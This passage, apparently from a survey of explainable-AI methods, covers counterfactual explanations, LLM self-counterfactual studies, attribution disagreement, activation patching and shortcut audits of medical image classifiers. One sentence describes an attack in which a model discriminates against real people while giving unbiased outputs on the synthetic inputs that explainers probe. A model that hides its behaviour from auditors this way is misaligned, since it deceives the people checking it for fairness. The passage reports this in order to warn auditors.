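The route suggests intermediate stages as well as a goal, but the approximations are rough. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) notes that implementations either judge a connection by the density of the data at its midpoint or don't estimate density at all. Strict settings may return no answer, and Poyiadzi and colleagues loosen them until one appears. The method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases, according to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), so 100,000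 applicants would mean 10 billion pairs. That paper's experiments used only a sample.

None of these methods accounts for the way one change causes another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves an applicant if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

Suppose a model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, which is enough for approval because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The ordinary counterfactual ignores this effect, so the raise it gives is two and a half times as large as necessary. In other cases, following the advice doesn't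 produce the desired result. For example, moving a rice paddy to the recommended altitude also lowers its temperature, which may cancel the benefit.

Karimi and colleagues search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input, and calculate all the effects of each action before running the network. This requires a complete causal model, with an equation for each feature and no hidden common causes, which a lender will rarely have. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided needing such a model. They also pointed out that ignoring causal links is reasonable when someone uses a counterfactual to look for errors in their records. Correcting a mistyped salary, for example, does not change the person's savings.

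### Images and adversarial noise

Running the same search directly on the pixels of a photograph usually produces a picture that looks identical to the original. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a full unit of brightness, from black to white, moves the network's score by only 0.001. If the search shifts every number by 0.01 in the direction that helps, which is too small a change for anyone to notice, the score moves by about 1.5, and that may well be enough to change the label.

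Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues observe that this is the same thing as a counterfactual. The network does give the changed image another label, but a person looking at the image learns nothing about what the network responds to. A distance that favours few changes does not solve the problem, since altering a few scattered pixels is no more meaningful. The changed image needs to resemble a real one as well as be close to the original.

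A generative model can supply that missing requirement. A generator G is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. The program first finds the z that best reproduces the original photograph, then changes z instead of the pixels, minimising

λ(f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z))

The generator mostly produces images like those in its training data, so the search has little room to add noise and has to change something visible, such as the shape of a mouth. Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, can also generate counterfactuals. The program adds some noise to the photograph, then removes it, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the desired label. Developers also use both approaches on medical scans.

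The generator is a separate model and can introduce its own errors. It may not reproduce the original image exactly, so the classifier should first run on the unedited reproduction. If the label is already different, the reproduction caused the change. Generators also tend to change features together if they occurred together in the training data. If glasses were more common on older faces, adding glasses may also add wrinkles, and the finished image does not show which of the two changed the classifier's output. Editing one feature at a time and rerunning the classifier can separate their effects.

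FACE uses real images instead of a generator. In one example, Poyiadzi and colleagues start from a handwritten zero and pass through other people's zeros until they reach an eight. The steps are smooth, but the resulting digit was written by someone else, and with photographs of people the result would show a different person's face.

An auditor who suspects a bias can choose a change to the input in advance and check whether the output changes too. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) takes this approach to bias in image models and compares it to a well-known hiring experiment, in which university staff assessed applications for a laboratory post that were identical except for the name and favoured those with a man's name. Testing a chosen change answers a narrower question than searching for one, but the auditor doesn't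 have to decide what counts as the nearest change.

### Choices that the reader does not see

An applicant who receives one counterfactual usually does not learn who chose it or how. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that this gives the lender a new kind of power. For example, loans come at different interest rates, so the lender has to decide which rate the suggested change should qualify the applicant for. The lender could choose the most profitable rate, and the applicant might never discover that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan.

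The scale used for each feature in the distance is another hidden choice. With one lender's data, $5,000 of extra income may count as much as a year of employment, while with a competitor's data it may take $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard the applicant would find it to earn more or stay in a job. Beretta (2026) argues in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that this difficulty is subjective, and presents a tool that lets people change the features themselves and watch the output. Beretta also counts the time that actions take to have their effects as part of the difficulty, and warns that ignoring this delay can make things worse for groups that are already disadvantaged.

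These remedies have drawbacks. To tailor advice to someone's circumstances, a lender must learn about their health, family and plans, which Barocas and colleagues consider a threat to the autonomy that the explanation should protect. Showing many counterfactuals, or letting people explore freely, avoids this intrusion but gradually reveals the model, so a company that wants to keep its model secret will resist giving the most helpful explanations.

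Even a well-chosen counterfactual can fail in practice, because what a person does to change one feature may also change others. An applicant who needs a higher income may find a better-paid job and be refused again because their length of employment has gone back to zero. The explanation did not mention length of employment because it did not need to change. Listing the features that must stay the same partly solves this problem, but it also reveals more of the model.

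A feature can also change while the applicant's situation stays the same. If an applicant moved a debt to a relative's credit card, Lender A's network would output an approval, but the household would owe as much as before. Barocas and colleagues argue that preventing this requires a model built on features that cause repayment. A lender could then have to give up other features that predict repayment well.

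Advice can also become outdated because lenders retrain their models regularly. The nearest counterfactual lies right at the edge of approval, where a small shift is enough to invalidate it. In the example from Karimi and colleagues, suppose the applicant increases their savings to $30,000 and the lender meanwhile raises its threshold to $230,000. The applicant now reaches $225,000 and is refused. With a margin of $10,000 above the old threshold, the applicant would have been approved, but would have needed $32,000 in savings. A developer can estimate a suitable margin by training several versions of the network on slightly different data and checking the counterfactual on each. Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should instead treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model changes.

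People rarely hit the exact value a counterfactual recommends. A network may favour applicants with two to four years in their job and reject those with five, so someone who waits too long loses the benefit. Running the network on values below and above the recommended one would reveal this. A developer can also require the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases, though this may reduce accuracy.

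### Counterfactuals that language models write about themselves

Users can ask a language model what change to its input would have changed its answer. This requires no search and the reply reads well, but it is only the model's prediction of its own behaviour. Users can test this prediction by making the suggested change and giving the edited input to the same model in a new conversation, where it cannot see its earlier answer.

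Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a test in which they could identify the nearest valid counterfactual exactly. In three separate tasks, seven models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, so the researchers could record a model's prediction for every one. They then asked the model for a counterfactual for each input and measured how much further it was from the input than the nearest valid counterfactual, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance between any two inputs.

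When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always changed their prediction, but they changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time and overshot by 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three tasks. To make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. Such an answer is valid but unhelpful, because a much smaller change would have been enough. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the nearest possible counterfactual.

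When asked for the smallest change, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. On the income task, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%. The valid ones were now very close to the nearest possible counterfactual, with o3 overshooting by only 0.01 to 0.02, but o3 produced a valid one only about 40% of the time. No model found the nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task. For an applicant, this second kind of failure is worse, because the model recommends a modest change that would not have helped.

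Mayne and colleagues investigated several possible causes, and the most likely is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model calculated distances correctly but treated the decision as belonging to an outside system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic did not explain them either, since o3 picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials.

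Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on ordinary text. The models judged whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their own answer. With a plain request, the edits worked this often:

| Model family | Size (parameters) | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
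|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points, whereas Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The two findings are compatible because the smallest model in the earlier study already had 27 billion parameters, and all the models in that study could easily reverse the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but in free text nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked, so their study cannot show whether large models still make larger edits than necessary. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

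The later study also found that a prompt can make these explanations look better to a reader while making them less accurate. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only those. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model edited film reviews this way, the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as important rose from 43% to 60%, and the edited reviews stayed closer to the originals. However, the share of edited reviews that reversed the model's answer fell from 92% to 82%.

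A self-written counterfactual is therefore best used as a first guess for an ordinary search. A program can run the model on the edited text, discard the text if the answer stays the same, and otherwise undo the edits one at a time for as long as the new answer holds. The remaining edits may not be the smallest possible change, but each one is necessary, and running the model has confirmed that together they change the answer.

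## Comparing the three answers when they differ

Running all three kinds of method on one decision usually gives answers that look inconsistent. The table shows these answers for the applicant (1,1), whom both lenders refuse. The attributions in the second row use the baseline (0,0).

| Method | Answer for lender A | Answer for lender B | What it distinguishes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
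| Plain gradient | 1 for each factor | 0 for each factor | Whether a slight change in one factor affects the output | That lender B's refusal depends on the factors at all |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values | 0.5 for each factor | 0.5 for each factor | Factors that contribute from factors that do not | Whether a refusal takes both factors or only one |
| Label of the unit | "Both factors present" (active) | "Neither factor present" (inactive) | The two rules | Whether the unit leads to refusal or approval |
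| Nearest counterfactual | Remove either factor | Remove both factors | How many factors have to change | That one factor is enough for lender B to refuse |

The answers for lender B are all correct, but they seem to contradict each other because the methods answer different questions. Slightly less debt would change nothing. The two factors contribute equally to the refusal when the applicant is compared with one who has neither. Approval would require removing both factors. Many disagreements between explanations arise in the same way.

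A disagreement between two attribution methods can be informative about the model even when their baselines or other settings differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes slightly too far in proposing that it is informative only as far as the methods share these settings. At lender B, a gradient of 0 and an integrated-gradients score of 0.5 together show that the output changes somewhere between the baseline and the applicant but is flat around the applicant. Someone who knows what each method measures learns more from the two scores than from either alone.

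### Finding out whether two explanations conflict

A developer can separate a real conflict from a difference of question in four steps:

1. Check that both explanations concern the same output of the same version of the model, and that they use the same baseline and the same grouping of features.
2. Rerun any method that relies on sampling with more samples. If the disagreement disappears, it was an approximation error.
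3. Restate each explanation as a prediction of what the model will do with some other input.
4. Find an input for which the two predictions differ, and run the model on it.

The first two steps follow a protocol in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which treats any disagreement that remains after them as real. They catch some simple mistakes, such as comparing a chart that explains the probability of refusal with one that explains the probability of approval, which reverses all the signs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that models with identical predictions can still differ in their attributions, so it is safer to record the model version with every explanation.

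*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the baseline matters, using a model that outputs 1 if 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5. Both inputs are 1. With the median input (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline, SHAP gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. With the training data as the baseline, the scores are 0.69 and 0.28. Yet lowering x2 to 0.49 changes the output, so a counterfactual may change only the input that SHAP scored at 0 with the median baseline. Both answers are right, because lowering x2 to its baseline value of 0.5 leaves the sum at exactly 0.5, which still gives an output of 1.

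The third step is necessary because an explanation can be read in several ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that explanations of the same form can make different claims, depending on their purpose and use. A score of 0.5 for debt could mean that debt accounts for half of the difference from the baseline, or that removing the debt would lower the output by 0.5. The second reading is a prediction that we can test with the input (1,0). Lender A outputs 0 and lender B outputs 1, so the prediction is wrong for both. We can predict both outputs correctly from the counterfactuals, or from the unit labels if we also know how each unit affects the output.

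For a large network, the test input should be realistic, or the result may only show how the network handles inputs unlike its training data. If the two explanations predict the same behaviour for every realistic input, their disagreement is unlikely to matter to someone who only wants to know what the model will do.

### Necessary and sufficient features

The lenders differ in whether each factor is necessary or sufficient for a refusal. A feature is necessary for an output if changing that feature alone changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the output whatever values the other features take, which is how *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a sufficient reason. Each factor is necessary but not sufficient for lender A's refusal, and sufficient but not necessary for lender B's.

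Whether sufficiency or necessity matters depends on the reader's purpose. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) links sufficiency to reproducing a failure and necessity to avoiding it. A refused applicant wants to avoid another refusal, so necessity is the relevant property.

When a feature has more than two possible values, "changing it" is ambiguous, because some new values may alter the output while others do not. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) counts a part of the input as a necessary reason only if every possible change to it alters the decision. Its example is a model that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the model chooses the cinema. Whether one changes the temperature, the activity or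 both, some new values still lead to the cinema, so the decision has no necessary reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method that gives only such reasons must sometimes give no answer. They also use "sufficient reason" for a change that is enough to alter the decision, which is almost the opposite of the meaning above, so readers may need to check which meaning a paper intends.

The same distinction applies inside a network. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Noising copies activations from an altered input into the normal run and shows which components are necessary. Denoising copies them in the other direction and shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a later component needs two earlier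 ones, as in lender A's rule, and the researcher patches them one at a time, noising detects both and denoising detects neither. If either is enough, as in lender B's, the results are reversed.

A developer who tries only one direction could therefore conclude that a unit with a sensible label plays no part in the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and so tend to miss backup paths, and proposes combining it with denoising. Backups are often imperfect, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a missing component's effect, so noising would still reveal the remaining 30% or so.

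### How often top-ranked features were necessary or sufficient

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues, who include the three creators of DiCE, used counterfactuals to score the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. They took 200 people from each of three datasets and searched for between one and eight counterfactuals per person, using DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues. The scores are:

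Necessity = share of the requested counterfactuals found when only this feature may change

Sufficiency = share found when every feature may change − share found when every feature except this one may change

If we request one counterfactual from lender A, high debt has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0. At lender B its necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1.

The datasets covered income in the 1994 US census (8 features), loans from LendingClub (8 features) and credit risk in Germany (20 features). On the German data, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and necessity was often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together nearly always produced a counterfactual. On the German and income data, sufficiency was close to zero because the searches almost always found counterfactuals without changing the top feature.

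LendingClub's data had one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company assigns using credit scores and other information. LIME ranked it first for 98% of people and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but its sufficiency, measured with DiCE, was still below 20%.

The test partly explains the low scores. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so its necessity cannot exceed one in eight when the search has to find eight different counterfactuals. We would also expect 17 features together to have more effect than one feature alone. The rankings were still informative, since higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. But an applicant who assumes that changing the top feature will reverse the decision will often be wrong.

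Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also studied a network that used 222 features to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. LIME's scores and SHAP's were almost uncorrelated. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second, because the third-ranked feature was the triage nurse's severity rating for about 26% of patients.

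The choice of method also affected how fair the model appeared. LIME gave more weight to patients' symptoms than to demographic details such as race and gender, while SHAP and a ranking of features by how often DiCE changed them gave more weight to the demographic details. The researchers acknowledge that SHAP may have done less well because they used a single median baseline.

### Pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps

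Showing two explanations together may prevent misunderstandings if one supplies what the other omits. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue that listing everything an explanation omits would overwhelm readers, so it is better to choose a second explanation that corrects the most likely mistake. For example, user studies have found that lay people often infer from a counterfactual how much each feature contributed, although counterfactuals don't show this.

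The framework begins with a table of what ten types of explanation, none of them internal visualisation, state and leave unstated. Four of them are:

| Explanation | What it states | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each feature contributed to one prediction | How features interact, and how important they are overall |
| Counterfactual | What changes would alter one prediction | How those changes would affect other predictions |
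| Global feature importance | How important each feature is overall | How important it is in one case, and how features interact |
| Analysis of the data | How feature values are distributed, including outliers | How this distribution affects predictions |

Xuan and colleagues then choose the second explanation by four criteria:

- Novelty means that it adds information. An attribution does not show whether a patient's values are unusual, but an analysis of the data does.
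- Granularity means that it can give a broader or more detailed view. Location may matter most for house prices in general, while size matters most for one particular house.
- Non-redundancy means that it avoids repetition. Decision rules and counterfactuals overlap heavily because both describe which feature values determine the output.
- Coherency means that the two share enough context for a reader to connect them. This is difficult with a counterfactual for one person and a ranking of features for everyone.

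The last example seems to conflict with the house price example, which also combines a general view with a single case. The difference may be that both explanations of house prices rank features, whereas the two explanations in the last example differ in type as well as in level of detail.

Three measures are meant to guide the choice. Information richness, H(X), is the amount of intelligible information in explanation X. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount that X and Y share, which should be low but not zero. Information gain is what Y adds to X:

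gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

These measures are still too loosely defined for anyone to calculate whether one pair is better than another. Xuan and colleagues suggest that length or the number of features could indicate richness, but they give no unit and no procedure for measuring the overlap.

The main example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. Feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, followed by factors such as blood pressure and exercise. A patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. The counterfactual instead changes the prediction through lower blood pressure and more exercise. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think these two factors matter most. Together, the explanations show that cholesterol contributed most but that a combination of smaller changes would alter the prediction.

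An attribution and a counterfactual can point to different features and both be correct, as in this invented example. Suppose a model adds up points and predicts a high risk at 10 or more. A patient has 6 points for cholesterol, 4 for blood pressure and 2 for lack of exercise, making 12. Cholesterol contributes the most, but if treatment can remove only 1 of its points, the total is still 11. Removing 2 points for blood pressure and 1 for lack of exercise brings the total down to 9. Xuan and colleagues say that the counterfactual implicitly accounts for interactions between features, but this model has none, so a patient can't tell from the two explanations whether features interact.

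The pair would not prevent the misreading of lender B's counterfactual either, because readers could still take equal scores for both factors to mean that the refusal required both. The explanation would have to add that either factor alone is enough. Xuan and colleagues left it to later user studies to test whether their pairs reduce misunderstanding more than a simple statement of each explanation's limits.

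### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between explanations is stronger evidence if the methods could easily have disagreed. Some methods are mathematically bound to agree. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's score back through the layers, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a common version of it reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases. Even attributions and counterfactuals can be linked this way. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, Shapley values match a ranking of features by how often counterfactuals change them.

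Other methods agree because they share a weakness. With a black baseline, for example, SHAP and integrated gradients both assign no importance to black pixels, even if the model relies on them. LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the model on combinations of features that may never occur in reality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but gives unbiased outputs on such combinations, so either method can produce an explanation that hides the discrimination. Comparing the model's outputs for realistic people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race, would be a better check than adding a second method of the same kind.

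Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built *XALIGN*, a tool that shows where explanations agree or contradict each other. It can extract if-then rules from the model itself because it works on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each row of the display is a feature, and each column is a range of its values. The colour of a square shows the average attribution, with red for values that favour the selected prediction and blue for values that count against it. The size of the square shows how many rules use that range. The user sees three displays side by side, one each for LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees).

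The researchers tried it on the same German credit data. All three attribution methods linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk, and many rules supported this. For applicants' other instalment plans, the three methods agreed with each other, but the rules indicated the opposite. The rule count and the attribution methods may again be measuring different things, because a rule adds to the count even if it affects very few applicants. In a second test, on weather data, one feature appeared in many rules but had little effect on the predictions. The three methods' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them estimate the same quantity, Shapley values.

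Users judge agreement by eye because the tool does not calculate it. All three experts who tried the tool agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The weather expert, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that agreement does not show that a model is correct or fair.

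They propose that users resolve contradictions with their knowledge of the subject and then improve the data, the rules or the choice of method, but they have not yet tested this step. Subject knowledge can reveal that a model's behaviour is implausible, but it is a poor way to choose between explanations, because an expert is likely to reject an explanation that faithfully describes an absurd rule the model uses.

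## Debugging a model with the three methods

Developers often use explanations to look for shortcuts, such as a hospital's mark that gives away the diagnosis on an X-ray. Each kind of method can help with the search, but none can confirm a shortcut alone. A developer can combine them in five steps:

1. Look for a reason to suspect a shortcut, such as a fall in accuracy on data from a new source.
2. Use feature attribution to find which parts of the input affect the output.
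3. Use counterfactuals or internal visualisation to work out which feature in those parts matters.
4. Change that feature, leave the rest of the input alone, and measure how far the output moves.
5. Retest the model on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used a similar process to examine classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

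### Suspecting a shortcut

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in X-rays very accurately. There was reason to be suspicious, because the X-rays with COVID-19 came from different sources than those without it. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, all without COVID-19, and 408 X-rays with COVID-19 from scientific papers and websites. A network could classify all of these images correctly just by recognising where each one came from.

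DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset in which both groups of X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. On new images from their training sources, the two classifiers had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. On the other dataset these fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the classifiers lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

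A fall like this can have causes other than a shortcut, and it is worth ruling them out first. The researchers tried simpler networks, in case the original was complex enough to memorise irrelevant details, but the gap remained. They also considered whether "COVID-19" meant something different in the two datasets. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap still remained when they counted only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

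Some shortcuts are visible without any explanation method. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged the X-rays from each source into a single image, the images differed in lettering and border brightness.

### Finding where the evidence is

The researchers then made heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages the scores over many baselines. They used X-rays without COVID-19 as baselines. X-rays from the other dataset gave similar maps, so the results did not depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

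Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look for the disease. But the maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters that mark the left or right side of the body) and arrows that appeared only in images from the online collection. Other maps emphasised the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one X-ray with COVID-19, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

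These maps highlighted several suspicious regions but did not show which features the network was using there. A bright spot on a letter is fairly easy to interpret, but a bright corner could mean that the network responds to the darkness of the border, the angle of the X-ray or the position of the patient's shoulders.

### Naming the feature with generated images

To narrow this down, DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of image generators. One made X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the other did the reverse. Two other networks judged whether the results looked real. To discourage unnecessary edits, the generators were also trained so that an image sent through both would come back nearly unchanged. Training took about a week for each dataset, compared with five hours for a classifier.

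The generators made the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, so a network could learn genuine signs of the disease from this data. They also frequently added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The borders probably reflected differences in how patients stood and how the X-rays were taken.

These generators learned from the labelled images and not from the classifiers. Their edits therefore showed differences between the two groups of X-rays that the classifiers could have used, but didn't necessarily use. The researchers ran the edited images through the classifiers, which reliably gave them the opposite label. They concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. The test shows only that the edits together were enough to change the output, not how much the cloudy lungs and the letters each contributed.

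Internal visualisation could help at this step by showing, for example, that a unit responds to letters near the edge of an image. DeGrave and colleagues did not need it because they already had features to test from the generated images.

### Changing one feature at a time

The researchers then swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the X-ray without COVID-19, the predicted odds of disease rose from about one in a million to roughly even. For the X-ray with COVID-19, the odds fell from about 22,000 to 1 to 79 to 1.

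Any edit may change a network's score, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the score of the X-ray with COVID-19 as much as the marker did, and only four raised the score of the other X-ray more. In a similar test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in X-rays with COVID-19, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. Only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

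These results confirm that the classifier used both features. They also show why a developer should look at the size of an effect, not only whether it is significant. After the swap, the X-ray with COVID-19 still had odds of 79 to 1, so the marker mattered but other evidence was enough for a confident diagnosis. That evidence could be the lungs or another shortcut. If either of two shortcuts is sufficient, as with the two risk factors at lender B, removing one at a time changes nothing, so it makes sense to remove suspected shortcuts together as well as separately.

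### Retesting on data where the shortcut is broken

Retesting a model on data from another hospital only reveals shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well in the second dataset as in the first. Differences in patients' positions also occurred in both. If such a feature is linked to the disease in both places, a classifier can use it and still do well on the outside test. Even the AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore overstate how much the classifiers had learned about the disease.

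A better retest uses data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the diagnosis. For laterality markers, a developer could collect X-rays in which each style of marker is equally common among patients with and without COVID-19. A classifier that relied only on the markers would then get an AUC of 0.5. After removing a shortcut and retraining, the developer should repeat the process, because the new network may have switched to a different shortcut.

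Repairing the model is hard if the shortcut and the label coincide perfectly. A common technique is to train the network to ignore which source an image came from. In the first dataset, ignoring the source would also mean ignoring the diagnosis, so DeGrave and colleagues ruled this technique out. They recommend collecting and processing the images the same way for both groups, and training on more informative labels, such as how severe the visible signs are.

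Developers can also check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can tell the images with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of these three was BIMCV, the source of the Spanish COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues used. They had combined these X-rays with images from elsewhere, which can create a shortcut even if the original dataset has none.

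### Skin-lesion classifiers and doctors who interpret the images

Letters on an X-ray are easy to spot, but only a specialist can interpret many visual features. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) therefore asked dermatologists to interpret generated images. They audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking harmless lesions.

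This time the researchers trained the generators together with the classifier they were examining, so that the generators would make only edits that changed the classifier's output. A generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. The dermatologists compared these versions with each other instead of with the original, because a generator might alter every image it produces in some irrelevant way.

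The researchers first discarded pairs that had visible defects or did not produce the intended outputs. Two dermatologists then examined the remaining pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed in their own words. Each pair explained a single output, but the combined notes on thousands of images described each classifier's general behaviour.

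In most pairs, the lesion was darker in one image than in the other, and the classifiers usually treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm when it assessed images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. It had not been trained on such images.

Other differences were more worrying. Hair, brown spots and the texture of the surrounding skin affected some classifiers, sometimes in opposite directions. Darker surrounding skin made classifiers more likely to predict melanoma in ordinary photographs, most noticeably for one that was trained only on light skin. The generated images could not show whether these classifiers were responding to skin colour or to lighting, because either can make skin look darker.

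The dermatologists also often noted that one image was pinker. Because software can change an image's colour precisely, the researchers could test this feature directly on 20,260 images. A pinker tint made the DeepDerm classifier more likely to predict a benign lesion and the Scanoma app more likely to predict a malignant one. Both results matched the dermatologists' notes. The effects of most other features remain less certain because no tool could reliably change them one at a time.

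The researchers believe that heat maps would have missed most of these features. A map can highlight a lesion, but the lesion's darkness, number of colours and pattern all occupy the same pixels, and a pink tint covers the whole picture. But dermatologists can only report differences they notice and can describe. The frequency with which they mention a feature also depends on how easy it is to see and how readily the generator changes it, so this frequency is a poor measure of how strongly the feature affects the classifier.

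### Looking for faults that nobody suspects

In both medical audits, researchers chose the right images to examine and recognised what they saw. To measure how well explanations work without such knowledge, other researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether the explanations reveal it. In an early example, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network still classified 97% of them correctly, so it had clearly learned to rely on them.

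Most of the 15 attribution methods the researchers tried gave weight to the background, but the methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers trained another network after reversing 10% of the labels and compared its heat maps for mislabelled pictures with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps looked much the same, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. A developer who suspects wrong labels should therefore check the labels instead of the maps.

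The shortcut in the bird pictures was in every image, and the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained one network to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. The attribution methods usually highlighted the tag when test images contained it, but the maps gave no clear sign of the fault when no test image did. The methods also did poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, even if the researchers knew about it.

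They also found many false alarms, in which the maps highlighted the tag for a network that did not use it. In several tests, these maps closely resembled those expected from a network that used only the tag. A highlighted marker therefore does not prove that a network uses a shortcut, so swapping the markers was an important step in the COVID-19 study.

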